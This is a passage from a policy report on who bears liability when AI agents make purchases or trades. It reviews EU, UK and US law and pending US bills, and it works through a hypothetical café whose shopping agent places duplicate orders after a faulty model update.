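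These rules will help less with agent commerce than they might seem to. They cover injuries to individuals, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving agents.

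In the UK, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. An agent's mistaken purchase may still count as authorised if the customer gave the agent permission to pay. Breeden listed liability for such payments among the open issues.

US brokers face a similar uncertainty. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that the SEC and FINRA consider a firm's duties unchanged when it uses generative AI to advise customers. A firm's duties are less clear when a customer brings an outside agent. In a letter to the SEC on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats pointed out that brokers' disclosures say they don't control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents. The lawmakers asked 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties, what liability AI developers have and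 when developers would need to register with the SEC.

The letter requested answers by 31 July but didn't change the law. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August.

### Proposals that are not law

Several US proposals would put more liability on developers.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | What it would do about liability |
|---|---|---|
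| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| CLAIM Act | Draft from Representative Lori Trahan | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill proposed in 2025 | Treat AI as a product; make deployers liable for unauthorised changes or misuse |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill before a Senate committee | Give agent providers duties to users, but leave losses from unauthorised actions undivided |

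*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act's liability rules ambitious, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers, and the legislation it outlines would let states adopt stronger protections. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm.

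The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would shift claims towards the firm that built the system. It could also give the deployer less reason to set its own limits, unless it remained liable for misusing the agent.

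The AI AGENT Act could conflict with gatekeeper liability. It would require large platforms to admit registered shopping agents on fair terms. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a registry run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that could quickly remove harmful products. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a platform could refuse an agent for security reasons but would have to report the refusal to the FTC. If platforms were also liable for agents' mistakes, they could face a claim for admitting an agent or a complaint for rejecting it. A law that created both duties would need to protect platforms that refuse agents based on published security tests.

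### A shopping agent's duplicate orders

Suppose a small café buys its supplies through an online shopping service. The service runs an agent on a rented model, so the service is the deployer and the café is the user. The model provider releases a faulty update. The agent then misreads order confirmations as failed orders and places $40,000 of duplicate orders on a marketplace, paying with the café's card.

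The café finds out the next morning. Sellers cancel $25,000 of orders that haven't shipped. They take back $10,000 of equipment but keep $1,500 for shipping and restocking. The other $5,000 was for milk and pastries that nobody can resell. The final loss is $1,500 + $5,000 = $6,500, much less than the value of the orders.

| Party | What its liability would depend on | Likely result under current US law |
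|---|---|---|
| Café (user) | Whether it gave the agent authority to order | Has to pay the sellers, then seek compensation |
| Shopping service (deployer) | Its contract, its testing and its spending limits | May owe compensation, but the contract may cap it |
| Marketplace | Whether it promised to block duplicates | Probably owes nothing |
| Payment network | Whether the payments exceeded the card's permissions | Probably owes nothing if they didn't |
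| Model provider | Its contract with the service, and how it tested the update | Probably owes the café nothing directly |

The orders probably bind the café, because the agent had permission to buy supplies and the orders looked valid to the sellers. The café would have a better argument against a seller who realised the orders were a mistake and shipped the goods anyway. A card dispute would probably fail, since the agent used a valid card and the goods matched the orders.

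The café's best claim is against the shopping service. The café could argue that a careful firm would have tested the new version or blocked repeated orders. But if the contract limits compensation to three months of fees at $100 a month, the café might recover only $300 and lose the other $6,200.

The marketplace could easily have noticed the duplicates. A broker subject to the Market Access Rule must have controls against duplicate orders, but no equivalent US rule covers a marketplace for café supplies. If one did, the marketplace might have to pay for the orders that a reasonable check would have stopped.

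The café has no contract with the model provider. US courts usually don't let a buyer recover purely financial losses from a product's maker through a product liability claim, and the EU's revised rules wouldn't cover this business's loss either. The SAFE AI Act might help if the final text counted the café as a third party. The shopping service could try to recover from the provider, but it would need records showing that the update caused the orders, and the provider's terms may limit the claim.

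A fairer contract would have the shopping service refund the café in full, because the café had no practical way to test the model. The service could then recover part of the money from the provider if the update arrived without notice or adequate testing. A daily spending limit of $5,000 would have been simpler still, and would have limited the loss to about $810 if the same proportion of orders had been recoverable.

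Like insurance, these contracts might fail if the same update affected thousands of businesses at once, because many shopping services couldn't pay what they owed. The model provider might be the only firm with enough money, but its contracts could limit its liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, which would give the provider a stronger reason to test each update on a few customers before releasing it to everyone.
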